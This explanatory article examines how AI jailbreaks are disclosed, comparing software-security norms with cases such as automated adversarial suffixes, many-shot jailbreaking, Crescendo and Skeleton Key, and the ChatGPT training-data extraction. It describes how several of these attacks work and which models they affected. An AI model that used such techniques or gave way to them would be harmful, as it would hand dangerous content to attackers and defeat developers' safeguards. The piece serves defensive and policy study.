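# How AI jailbreaks are disclosed: early mentions, changed names and the norms of publication

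## What disclosure means in software security and what jailbreaks change

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes an AI model produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these safeguards by training their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and often by adding filters around the model. Some jailbreaks work for only one kind of request, while a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests, though possibly on only one model.

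Anyone who finds a jailbreak has to decide whom to tell, when, and how much to say. They can report it privately to the developer (the company that makes the model and can change its safeguards), publish everything online immediately, or keep quiet. Security researchers have argued about this choice in ordinary software for about thirty years. AI researchers adopted most of their vocabulary and habits, though these don't fit jailbreaks perfectly.

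### How a jailbreak differs from a software flaw

Jailbreaks are easy to confuse with prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, and the model follows them. The victim is usually the user, who may have asked only for a summary of an inbox that contains the attacker's email. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. The terminology adds to the confusion, since Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* gives "direct prompt injection" as another name for a jailbreak.

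An ordinary software flaw is a mistake in code or design. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program writes more data into a section of memory than the section can hold, and an attacker uses the excess to run their own commands. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) quotes the definition behind the main public catalogue of such flaws, which describes a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Jailbreaks don't fit this definition well. Microsoft explains that the attacker already has legitimate access to the model, and that the jailbreak does not by itself expose another user's data or give control of the system. A chatbot that provides instructions for a nerve agent has not leaked anyone's files or stopped running, and its answer could be called a loss of integrity only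 by stretching the term.

Cattell and colleagues therefore proposed a wider term, "flaw", for any unexpected behaviour of a model outside the intent and scope of its design. The term clearly covers jailbreaks, as long as the developer has written down that intent and scope.

### Silence, full disclosure and coordination

Under non-disclosure, everything about a flaw stays private, sometimes because the finder has signed a contract not to discuss it (a non-disclosure agreement, or NDA). In a milder form, the finder reports the flaw privately and the company decides whether to publish it. Most bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, still work this way, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a survey from the disclose.io project. The weakness is that a company can ignore a report without the public finding out.

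In full disclosure, by contrast, the finder publishes all the details at once, without waiting for a fix, and typically includes a proof of concept, a working example of the attack. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* summarises the defenders' argument that users deserve to know what is wrong with the products they rely on and can then press the vendor to act. (CERT/CC is the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes flaw reports to the affected companies and publishes notes on them.) The drawback is that attackers can read the published details too.

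In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed period of silence, called an embargo. Many people still call this "responsible disclosure", a phrase CERT/CC avoids because it draws attention to who is good and who is bad. Microsoft began promoting the word "coordinated" in 2010, according to TechTarget's *What is a vulnerability disclosure and why is it important?*, but the company's 2024 Skeleton Key report went back to "responsible".

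Coordination is hard to enforce. *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, an order from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to federal agencies, warns that anyone who holds information about a flaw can publish it at any time. Coordination therefore depends on a bargain. In *Expanding Transparency*, Google promises to answer promptly and fix flaws in a sensible time, and asks for reasonable notice before the finder publishes.

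### One case from report to credit

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products. In 2025 it found that a driver for the video chip in the Pixel 10 phone let ordinary programs write directly to the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. The team reported the flaw privately to Google's Android group that November. Android's engineers shipped a patch in February 2026, 71 days after the report, and the researchers later described the whole attack publicly, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that May.

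The fullest recent description of what should happen between those dates is CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and the UK. The finder sends a summary, ideally with the smallest proof of concept that shows the problem. The vendor acknowledges it within a set time, such as two or three business days, then works out how serious the flaw is and writes a fix. It should let the finder test the fix, and should also look for other flaws of the same type. Then it obtains an identifier, agrees a publication date with the finder, and issues a public advisory that names the affected versions and the remedy and credits the finder, if the finder wants credit. The guidance also asks vendors to offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action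 against people who test in good faith, and to avoid both NDAs and silent fixes (those shipped without saying what they repair).

The identifier comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, which dates from 1999. It consists of a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2025-54957, a flaw in a Dolby audio decoder that the Pixel attack also used. The non-profit MITRE Corporation manages the system, authorises other organisations, many of them vendors, to issue numbers for their own areas, and settles disputes. Each record identifies the product and usually the type of weakness, with a severity score on a common scale. A hospital's IT department can then check whether its software is affected, and two researchers can be sure they mean the same bug. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,000 vulnerabilities for 2026 by November, more than double the total for 2025, according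 to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

### Project Zero's deadlines

The Pixel flaw had a 90-day deadline, and Project Zero's deadlines have shaped expectations in the field more than anything else. Google's researchers introduced them out of frustration after letting vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes had taken over six months, and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019, last updated July 2025). By that update, the team had counted 2,131 flaws under the 90-day rule and published 95 of them without a patch, so vendors had met the deadline about 95.5 per cent of the time.

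From 2021, Google Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to release a patch. If a vendor met that deadline, the team held back the details of the flaw for another 30 days after the patch so that users could install it. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a flaw patched on day 47, whose details came out on day 77.

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero scrapped the extra month. It now publishes the details 90 days after its report, whether or not a fix exists. The limit drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Three exceptions remain: flaws that attackers are already using, which fall under a separate Google policy; flaws whose details someone else has published; and cases where the vendor asks for publication. Hardware flaws may also get more time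 in rare cases.

The reason is that AI is now used as a tool for finding bugs. Silvanovich (2026) argues in *Policy and Disclosure* that language models make it more likely that several parties will find the same flaw during an embargo, and that attackers can now turn a patch into a working attack almost immediately. There is decent evidence for both. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. In another case from the spring of 2026, a researcher agreed on a five-day embargo with the makers of Linux distributions, but it collapsed within hours because others had found and published the same class of flaw.

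The new timetable has critics. Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden switch would expose unfixed bugs to attackers, and that a harsh deadline could push them to fix the bugs it reported before more serious ones. The researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted by ITPro, expects that maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up".

Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosure policies too, but these cover bugs the companies find in other people's software. For reports it sends from January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). OpenAI left its timelines open-ended in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025). Neither policy sets a date after which an outsider may publish a jailbreak of Claude or ChatGPT.

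### Announcing a flaw before describing it

Staged disclosure means making a flaw public in steps, for example its existence first and its details later. Project Zero began a trial of this on 29 July 2025. Willis (2025) announced that the team would publish the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. The team would withhold technical details and proof-of-concept code until the deadline.

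The early notice was meant to reach companies further down the supply chain. A chip maker may finish a fix months before the phone makers that use its chips include it in their own updates, and phone owners remain exposed until they do. An early notice prompts the phone makers to start asking about the fix. Willis conceded that it would bring "unwelcome noise and attention" to vendors with no companies downstream.

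Google Project Zero's *reporting transparency* page gives few details about each report. In its update of 3 November 2026, the entry for one report to Apple showed only the product, "macOS Frameworks", the report date of 30 October and the deadline of 28 January 2027. Once a vendor has fixed a flaw, the page adds a date to the entry. Microsoft, for example, took eight days to fix one Windows flaw reported that October. The page also lists missed deadlines, including five for Google's own Android and Pixel products.

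Early notice of a software flaw probably doesn't help attackers much. Google Project Zero points out that all complex software has flaws, so hearing that someone has found one in Android's media server gives an attacker little useful information. That argument is weaker for jailbreaks, where the name of a technique or a one-line summary may already reveal the idea. Microsoft roughly followed this sequence of early notice and later detail in 2024, when it mentioned a jailbreak in a talk before publishing the full report.

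### What fails to carry over

Disclosure in software security assumes that a flaw can be fixed and that people can tell when it has been. A programmer closes a buffer overflow by adding a check on the length of the data. Cattell and colleagues note that the remedy for a model may be to retrain it, change its architecture or redefine its purpose. Developers also add safeguards around the model. For Skeleton Key, Microsoft advised filtering inputs and outputs, strengthening the system prompt and monitoring for abuse, and it spoke of mitigating the jailbreak's impact. A filter that catches one version of a jailbreak may well miss a reworded one.

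The 90+30 disclosure deadline depended on the date a flaw was fixed, which Google Project Zero often struggled to establish even for ordinary code. The new rule doesn't depend on that date, so on paper it would suit jailbreaks better. But Project Zero had defended publishing unfixed bugs partly by arguing that a patch usually follows soon after a missed deadline. Nobody can promise that for a jailbreak, and a rigid deadline could mean publishing one that stays usable for a long time.

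A jailbreak may also affect many developers at once. Skeleton Key worked on seven models from six companies, and Microsoft told the affected companies before it published. Software security also deals with shared flaws. Project Zero extended its deadline for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws, to 216 days. When a flaw is in a shared software library, though, one maintainer can write a fix that everyone else can adopt. Companies that train their models separately have no common code to patch. The finder has to brief all of them, and CISA warns that an embargo is more likely to leak when more people are party to it.

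Jailbreaks are also hard to prove, because the same input can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single screenshot shows little. Cattell and colleagues make a comparison with spam filters, which everyone expects to make mistakes. They consider a report of one missed email nearly worthless, but a report of an easy way to get any email through valuable. A good jailbreak report presumably also has to describe a method and give its success rate over many attempts. With hosted models, which run on the developer's own computers, users often can't see which version they are talking to, and outsiders can no longer reproduce the problem once the developer has changed something.

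For these reasons, the CVE system is poorly suited to jailbreaks. Identifiers for hosted services are rare, and in 2024 Cattell and colleagues could identify only two CVEs that MITRE recognised for machine-learning systems. In 2019, for example, Skylight Cyber found a way around Cylance's AI-based malware detector. CERT/CC published a note about the flaw, as it later did for some jailbreaks, but the flaw never received a CVE number.

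Publishing a jailbreak carries a different risk from publishing a software vulnerability. Google Project Zero releases proof-of-concept code because an attacker would almost always need to do substantial further work to turn it into a usable attack. Some jailbreaks need special software or a great many attempts, but many are just text, so the proof of concept is already an attack that anyone can try. That is why the amount of detail to publish became a separate dispute.

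The problem is worst for models that people can download, such as Meta's Llama 3, which was on Microsoft's list. Meta can release a better version, but it cannot recall the copies already on other people's computers. Unpatched software also stays in use, but someone running a vulnerable web server wants the patch because an attack would harm them, while someone who downloaded a model to jailbreak it has good reason to keep the old copy. An embargo can still give businesses that run the model for their customers time to respond, and it can help improve the next version, but it cannot lead to a general fix.

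### Where jailbreaks are easier to handle

Hosted models have a large advantage over ordinary software because the developer can put a new filter in front of the model and protect every conversation immediately, without users installing anything. Microsoft did this for the models it manages on Azure, its cloud service, and also updated the technology behind its Copilot assistants. Hosting nearly eliminates the "patch gap", the delay between a fix's release and its installation, which is a major concern for Project Zero. Attackers can probe the new filter from outside, but they have no patch to take apart, so they can't compare the code before and after.

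If so, the embargo for a jailbreak of a hosted model could often be short. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests that a continuously updated cloud service might reasonably commit to 30 days, compared with 180 for a complex embedded device. Updating some filters should take far less time. A short embargo is harder to justify when the jailbreak works on several companies' models, since it has to last until the slowest company has a fix, or when customers have built their own products on a model and have to configure its protections themselves.

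Central control also makes silent fixes very easy. A developer can block a technique overnight without announcing it or changing the model's visible name, and outsiders will find only that an input that used to work now fails. They can't tell from that whether the developer fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked that wording, and other developers whose models share the weakness may never hear of it.

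## 2023 to April 2024: researchers begin to warn developers before publishing

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users jailbroke it the same day. A post on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long been interested in AI risk, recorded some of their methods. Other users published theirs on Twitter (now X) or on jailbreakchat.com, a website devoted to jailbreaks. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) cites both the post and the website as examples of users publishing jailbreaks.

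Nobody seems to have expected these users to warn OpenAI first, probably because jailbreaks were so common that holding each one back for 90 days would have achieved little. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud, helped to test GPT-4 in early 2023, before Microsoft built it into its Bing Chat service. He recalled in *Mark Russinovich Talks Jailbreaks* (2024), an episode of the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, that jailbreaks were "really trivial to find" at that time and that the testers came up with new ones every few days.

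OpenAI could also read the forums, so posting a jailbreak openly informed the developer at the same time as everyone else. Russinovich and colleagues report that researchers who later tried publicly posted jailbreaks found that most no longer worked, though some still did.

Some private reporting took place between business partners. Microsoft's testers kept their jailbreaks in spreadsheets, and the Bing team built defences against them and shared the findings with OpenAI. In 2023 Anthropic proposed something similar for competing companies. Its *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* describes a process for developers to tell one another about significant risks they discover and ways to reduce them. Anthropic modelled the idea on coordinated disclosure in software and had started a pilot with other AI companies, but admitted that nobody yet knew what good practice would look like. The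 proposal set no deadlines and covered only developers, so it offered no guidance to students or hobbyists who found jailbreaks.

### July 2023: automatically generated jailbreaks

In July 2023 researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and the Bosch Center for AI published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes a program that searches for text which makes a model comply when added to a forbidden request. The program found universal jailbreaks using only smaller models that anyone can download, but these jailbreaks also worked on several companies' models. Success rates reached 84 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66 per cent against Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1 per cent against Claude.

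The team had been working on Meta's downloadable model, with no initial plan to attack commercial chatbots, when one member, Zifan Wang, tried the method on ChatGPT and it worked, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*. The university's account doesn't date this. Before publishing, the team shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, but neither the paper's disclosure paragraph nor the project website gives a date for this.

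The attack still worked when it was published, despite the warning. On 27 July the programmer Simon Willison (2023) tried one of the published examples on ChatGPT, and it succeeded. On their website, Zou and colleagues predicted that the exact examples would probably stop working "after some time", but they doubted that developers could ever fully fix the underlying problem. The researchers therefore don't seem to have waited for a fix before publishing.

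They released the method, the code and real outputs from the chatbots, though for the website they chose outputs that were vague or indirect enough to do relatively little harm. They justified publishing in full by arguing that the technique was easy to implement, that similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and that any dedicated team would eventually have found it. They also argued that a new method would add little harm for the time being, because many handmade jailbreaks were already in circulation. The team wanted to make the danger clear as companies began to let models act with more autonomy. Matt Fredrikson, a co-author, said in the university's announcement that understanding an attack is often the first step towards a defence.

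The researchers' own comparison weakens the argument about handmade jailbreaks. They say on the same website that handmade jailbreaks take a lot of manual effort and that developers can often patch them easily, whereas their program could generate a virtually unlimited supply. Still, someone who wanted harmful text from ChatGPT in the summer of 2023 probably had easier options than running an optimisation program.

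### November 2023: 90 days' notice to OpenAI

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found a kind of prompt that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and reproduce passages of its training data, some of which contained personal details such as a real email address and phone number. The team spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than ten thousand passages, which they confirmed by matching the output against nine terabytes of text from the internet. Because the attack exposed other people's data, it fits the traditional definition of a software vulnerability better than that of a jailbreak.

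This is the only one of the four cases with a full set of dates, which the team gives on its web page *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. Milad Nasr noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on a different paper. The team understood it on 31 July, when they found that long stretches of the output also appeared in a public dataset. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, discussed the details with the company, and published on 28 November, 90 days after sending the draft. They also sent early drafts to the makers of the downloadable models they had studied.

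Nasr and colleagues described the 90 days as a standard disclosure timeline, which they evidently took from software security. Nasr and Nicholas Carlini had also worked on the automated jailbreaks published that July, so they may have carried over the practice of telling developers from that work. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) is an older precedent: researchers informed OpenAI when they recovered training data from GPT-2, a much earlier model.

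An embargo was relatively easy to arrange in this case because the attack on ChatGPT did not work on any other company's commercial model that the team tested, so only OpenAI had to respond. The fix may not have reached every customer. 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reports that ChatGPT refused when a journalist tried the attack after publication. The Decoder used a version of the same model through Microsoft's Azure cloud and apparently could still trigger the behaviour, according to its article *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*.

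The team never claimed that OpenAI had solved the problem. Their web page separates the exploit, the particular prompt they used, from the vulnerability, which is that the model has memorised training data and can stop behaving like a chatbot. OpenAI could block the prompt with a simple filter, but somebody might find a very different prompt that extracts the same data. After the 90 days, the researchers published everything, including the working prompt and 100 of the longest passages they had recovered. They believed this was now safe, and they wanted to warn companies against using language models for privacy-sensitive work without extreme safeguards.

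### April 2024: Anthropic briefs its competitors

On 2 April 2024 Anthropic published a technique called many-shot jailbreaking. It exploits the very long inputs that newer models accept, by filling them with examples of the behaviour the attacker wants. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) showed in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that it worked on Anthropic's own Claude 2.0, on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on models from Meta and Mistral. They also found that larger models tended to be more vulnerable.

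In its accompanying post, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic says it briefed other AI developers in advance and confidentially shared the details with researchers at universities and competing companies. The post does not date the discovery or the briefings. The briefings appear to put the 2023 proposal into practice, although the post does not mention the pilot.

By the time of publication, Anthropic had put some defences in place. Training a model to refuse such inputs only delayed the jailbreak, because an attacker could overcome the training with a longer input. Changing the input before it reached the model worked better, and in one test cut the attack's success rate from 61 to 2 per cent. Anthropic was still examining how much these changes would reduce the model's usefulness.

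Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing. It hoped other researchers would help find a solution sooner if they knew about the problem. It wanted to encourage a culture in which developers and researchers share exploits openly. It thought somebody else would probably discover the technique soon, if they hadn't already. It believed current models did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks, which made this a good time to work on jailbreaks.

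Anil and colleagues limited that last reason to the present, writing that the benefits of disclosing new jailbreaks "currently outweigh" the risk that many people will adopt them. With a more capable model, the same reasoning could lead a company to keep a jailbreak private.

Anthropic also released less than the July 2023 team had, but this made its technique only slightly harder to copy. The researchers explained many-shot jailbreaking in detail but withheld their code and the internal model, which had no safety training, that they had used to write the examples. When Russinovich and his co-authors later wanted to compare the technique with one of their own, they found no published code, and the public model that Anthropic's researchers had suggested as a substitute did not produce usable examples. They took examples from an existing dataset instead, and the attack still succeeded on 43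 of 50 test requests to GPT-4 at least once in ten attempts.

### April 2024: Microsoft's Crescendo

Russinovich and colleagues submitted their paper on Crescendo on 2 April 2024, the same day as Anthropic's announcement. Crescendo is a jailbreak in which the user gradually leads the model towards a forbidden answer over several turns of conversation, using requests that each look harmless. It worked for nearly every kind of forbidden request the team tried by hand, on chatbots from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

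Russinovich described the discovery a few months later on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast. He and Ronen Eldan of Microsoft Research had both been testing GPT-4, and when they discussed their findings they realised that each had found the same approach. He did not say when this happened. Over the Christmas holidays of 2023 he tried the technique by hand on the major models, and all of them were vulnerable.

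Russinovich and colleagues state in the February 2025 version of their paper that they privately reported Crescendo to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft itself, then waited three months. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Crescendo*, also put the notice three months before publication. Counting back from 2 April 2024 gives early January, only days after the Christmas tests. That would fit Microsoft's claim on its security blog that it "quickly shared" its findings with other vendors. However, neither account gives an exact date, and the three months could instead run up to the paper's later publication at a conference.

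The researchers sent the companies worked examples and Crescendomation, a tool that carries out the attack automatically, and offered to help with defences. They made sure that each company had received the report, which sometimes meant contacting several people at the same company. An outsider would probably have found this harder than a team from Microsoft did. No company complained or asked for more time, and one worked with the researchers to improve its filters.

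Microsoft's blog post, also from April, concentrates on defence. Ordinary filters missed Crescendo because they examined one message at a time, and each message was harmless on its own. Microsoft gave its filters the whole conversation and found that this alone made the jailbreak much less effective. It also added a separate AI system to look for attacks and updated the technology behind its Copilot assistants. The post asked anyone who finds a flaw in an AI platform to follow the owner's responsible disclosure practices, a request nobody had made of the people posting on forums in 2022.

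These measures reduced the problem but did not end it. In the June 2024 podcast Russinovich said that all the major models he had tested were still susceptible, and that developers could not fix the weakness in existing models because it was inherent in how they work. In July 2025 he and Salem still knew of no defence against jailbreaks of this type except filters on the model's output, although Microsoft had earlier had success with filters on the input. By then the researchers had released Crescendomation as part of PyRIT, Microsoft's free toolkit for testing AI systems. They argued that developers needed it to check new models because most existing defences dealt only with single messages.

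### How much warning the developers got

| Case | Discovery | Private notice | Publication | What the researchers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | No date given | Before publication, no date given | July 2023 | Method, code and examples |
| *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* | 11 July 2023 | 30 August 2023 | 28 November 2023 | Method, working prompt and 100 recovered passages |
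| Anthropic | No date given | Before publication, no date given | 2 April 2024 | Method and results, without code |
| Russinovich and colleagues | By Christmas 2023 | Three months before publication | 2 April 2024 | Method and examples, and later the automated tool |

All four teams told at least some of the affected developers before they told the public, but only the ChatGPT training-data team published a full timeline. For the automated jailbreaks and many-shot jailbreaking, the notice could have been several months or a few days, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether the developers had a reasonable chance to respond.

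None of the teams expected developers to find a complete fix soon, and Russinovich thought one was impossible for current models. Advance notice gave companies a chance to block the known versions of an attack, but the length of the embargo was rather arbitrary because there was no patch to wait for.

Each team also included employees of a large AI developer: Google DeepMind in the two 2023 cases, then Anthropic and Microsoft. They presumably knew whom to contact and could expect an answer. These cases show that researchers could warn developers privately before the industry had settled on a procedure, but they are weak evidence of how an unknown researcher would have fared.

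### Would others have found the techniques anyway?

Two of the teams justified publication partly by arguing that others would find the same attacks. Zou and colleagues believed that any dedicated team could discover their method, and Anthropic expected somebody to find many-shot jailbreaking soon. Researchers who want to publish have an interest in believing this, so the claim is worth checking against what others had already done.

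The evidence that others would soon have made the same discovery is weakest for the automated jailbreaks. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that every element of their method had existed before in a similar form, but they credit its success to a careful combination of those elements. On one test their program succeeded 88 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for the best earlier method and zero for two others. Some earlier researchers had reported that they could not produce reliable attacks by automatic search. Zou and colleagues also say that their method was straightforward to implement, but this supports only the claim that it was easy to copy once published, not that it was easy to find. Others might well have found it, but the team's results don't suggest that they were about to.

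Anthropic had a better case, because trying a known jailbreak with a longer input was a fairly obvious next step. Anil and colleagues cite two groups that had published short versions of the same jailbreak in 2023. Those versions mainly lacked length, and developers were making longer inputs possible. At the start of 2023 a typical model could take in about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly a long essay, and by April 2024 some could take in a million.

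The strongest evidence of rediscovery comes from the ChatGPT training-data flaw, although that team did not use rediscovery as an argument for publishing. In a footnote, Nasr and colleagues report that several independent researchers found the same exploit in early August 2023, and link to a Twitter post about it. OpenAI did not receive its private notice until 30 August, so the trick was already public when the embargo began. The other researchers did not realise that the output was training data, which Nasr's team had also missed for almost three weeks. The embargo therefore kept private only the explanation of why the behaviour mattered. The team later remarked that, as far as they could tell, nobody had noticed how often ChatGPT reproduced its training data, though others had seen it do so.

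Russinovich and Eldan each discovered Crescendo, though the coincidence is less surprising because they worked for the same company and were testing the same model for the same purpose. Other groups were also exploring jailbreaks that build up over a conversation, and Russinovich and colleagues compare Crescendo with two of them, Contextual Interaction Attack and Chain of Attack. The general idea seems unlikely to have stayed secret for long.

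The claim is reasonably well supported for many-shot jailbreaking and Crescendo, partly supported for the training-data flaw, and still unproven for the automated jailbreaks. Where it holds, it mainly supports a short embargo, the conclusion Project Zero later reached for software. It is a weaker argument for releasing finished tools such as Crescendomation, because someone who arrives at the idea independently still has to build the tool.

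## April to June 2024: Microsoft's Master Key talk and Skeleton Key report

In April 2024, the same month Microsoft published Crescendo, Mark Russinovich found a simpler jailbreak. It persuades a model that its rules of conduct have changed, so the model answers requests it would normally refuse. The user can make these requests directly, without the gradual, indirect conversation that Crescendo needs.

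In its written report of 26 June, Microsoft called the technique Skeleton Key and noted that Russinovich had covered it "briefly" as Master Key at the company's Build conference in May. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Details 'Skeleton Key' AI Jailbreak Technique* also described a mention in a talk followed by the details. Both accounts left out a podcast that Microsoft had released a week before the report, in which Russinovich explained how the jailbreak worked.

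| Date in 2024 | Occasion | Name used | What became public | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April and May | Microsoft's tests | None in public | Nothing | Everything |
| 21–23 May | Talk at Build | Master Key | The technique's existence, and possibly more | A written description |
| 4 June | General guide to jailbreaks | None | General advice on defence | Any mention of the technique |
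| 19 June | Podcast | Masterkey | How Russinovich found it, how it works, five vulnerable models | Specific defences, any word of notice to other developers |
| 26 June | Written report | Skeleton Key | Seven vulnerable models, eight content categories, defences | Success rates, sample sizes, the date of the notice |

### The discovery and the talk

Russinovich told the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that he found the jailbreak by chance one Sunday evening, while playing on his couch with Llama 3, Meta's new downloadable model. At first he took it for a gap in Meta's safety training. Then he found that it also worked on Google's Gemini Ultra, GPT-3.5, Mistral Large and Claude 3 Opus, although some of the models needed a slightly altered version. Only GPT-4 resisted it, though the jailbreak worked on that model too under certain circumstances.

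He didn't say which Sunday it was. Meta released Llama 3 on Thursday 18 April 2024, so unless he had early access, the first possible date is 21 April. That fits the report, in which Microsoft dates its tests to April and May. It also means that he presented the technique at a conference at most about a month after that Sunday.

Build is Microsoft's annual conference for programmers, and the 2024 event ran in Seattle from 21 to 23 May. Russinovich's session, "Inside AI Security" (session code BRK227), surveyed the whole field. A short notice by the blogger kurtsh (2024), in *TRAINING*, lists backdoors, poisoned data, prompt injection and Microsoft's methods of testing and defence among its subjects, but does not mention Master Key. The podcast's host, Sherrod DeGrippo, recalled a passage on corrupting a model's training data by planting a false Wikipedia article just before a company copied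 the site. Given this range of subjects, Master Key, which was then a few weeks old, can have taken up only part of the session.

It is less certain how much of the jailbreak the audience saw. Microsoft says only that the talk covered it "briefly", and SecurityWeek reported only a mention. Neither account describes a demonstration or lists the models that Russinovich named on stage. The session was public, since the podcast's episode notes link to a recording on YouTube.

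Russinovich had found this jailbreak in an evening by typing questions, without special tools. So if he gave even one sentence of explanation at Build, a skilled listener could probably have worked out the rest.

### A guide and a podcast in June

Microsoft (2024) published a general guide to jailbreaks on 4 June, roughly two weeks after the talk. The tests were over by then, but the guide used Crescendo as its example and did not mention Master Key. Microsoft promised that its future reports on new jailbreaks would describe how each technique worked, with "evidential testing results", explain how it had updated its own systems, and give advice on detection and defence. It also promised to follow responsible disclosure, so that the affected companies had "suitable time" to respond.

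Microsoft released the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast episode on 19 June but almost certainly recorded it in the last days of May or the first days of June. In it, Russinovich mentioned events a few days after Build and spoke of a forthcoming post that would compare language models to eager junior employees, a comparison that appears in the guide of 4 June. The recording date may explain why he and DeGrippo still said "Masterkey". But the episode notes also use that name and link to the guide, so someone at Microsoft was still writing "Masterkey" on or after 4 June.

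Russinovich described the attack in enough detail for a listener to repeat it. He recounted roughly what he had typed and how the model had replied, explained what he had changed for models that were harder to jailbreak, and gave examples of the harmful requests that then succeeded. He offered no defence specific to the attack and did not mention telling Meta, Google, Mistral or Anthropic about it.

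Microsoft released the part most useful to an attacker on 19 June, in a conversation, and the part most useful to defenders a week later, so the case was not simply a brief mention followed by full documentation. During that week, a company with a product built on Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large had only the guide's general advice, such as keeping logs of conversations and setting filters to the strictest suitable level. In coordinated disclosure, a finder normally publishes the remedy with the description of the flaw, or before it.

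The week probably did little harm. A podcast for security specialists has a smaller audience than a report that the technology press covers, and other jailbreaks were easy to find. In May the UK's AI Safety Institute had found that all five models it tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, according to Security Boulevard's *Skeleton Key the Latest Jailbreak Threat to AI Models* (2024). Still, Microsoft had at least two weeks between recording and release to cut the passage. Perhaps it considered the technique safe to discuss because the other companies already knew about it, or perhaps the podcast's editors were not involved in the disclosure.

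### What the written report added

The report came out on 26 June, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft details threat from new AI jailbreaking method*. Microsoft's report lists seven affected models: Meta's Llama 3 (70 billion parameters), Google's Gemini Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Cohere's Command R Plus. Russinovich had not named GPT-4o or Command R Plus in the podcast, and he had mentioned Gemini Ultra instead of Gemini Pro. Either he misremembered, or Microsoft tested both Google models and listed only one.

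Microsoft labels Llama 3 and Gemini Pro "base" models and the other five "hosted", without explaining the difference. Researchers usually use "base" for a model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, but the listed version of Llama 3 had already had that training. The label may mean that Microsoft tested these two without the filters that surround a finished product. If so, success against them shows less than success against a hosted model with its filters on.

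For each model, Microsoft tried requests about explosives, bioweapons, political content, self-harm, racism, drugs, graphic sex and violence. It reports that all the affected models "complied fully and without censorship". By that description, Skeleton Key was a universal jailbreak, and it also worked on models from six companies.

The report contains no figures to support this. Microsoft does not state how many requests it tried in each category, how often it repeated them or how many attempts failed, so "complied fully" could rest on one attempt per category or on hundreds. Microsoft had noted in its own guide three weeks earlier that a model does not always produce the same output from the same input, which is a good reason to give a success rate. Russinovich and his co-authors did give such figures when they tried Anthropic's many-shot technique for the Crescendo paper, reporting the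 number of test requests, the number that succeeded and the number of attempts allowed. For Skeleton Key, the "evidential testing results" that Microsoft had promised on 4 June consisted of a list of models, a list of subjects and a screenshot.

That screenshot showed a model refusing a request and then complying. The attack's wording was legible, and at least one news site typed it out in its article. Readers therefore had enough information to repeat the attack but not to judge how reliable it was.

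Unlike the other models, GPT-4 resisted the jailbreak in ordinary chat, but not when the attacker put it in the system message, the standing instructions that a product's developer gives the model before the user's first message. Most software built on GPT-4 doesn't let users write the system message, but people who connect to the model directly through its programming interface (API) can, so they could still use the jailbreak. Microsoft concluded that GPT-4's ability to tell the system message from the user's text was making it harder for attackers to override the model's behaviour.

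This is the most informative result in the report, because it points to something a developer can train into a model. Microsoft does not explain why the technique worked on GPT-4o, OpenAI's newer model, which was among the seven affected. Digital Watch, apparently misreading "4o", listed "GPT 3.5 and 4.0" among the affected models, and so reported the reverse of what Microsoft had found about GPT-4.

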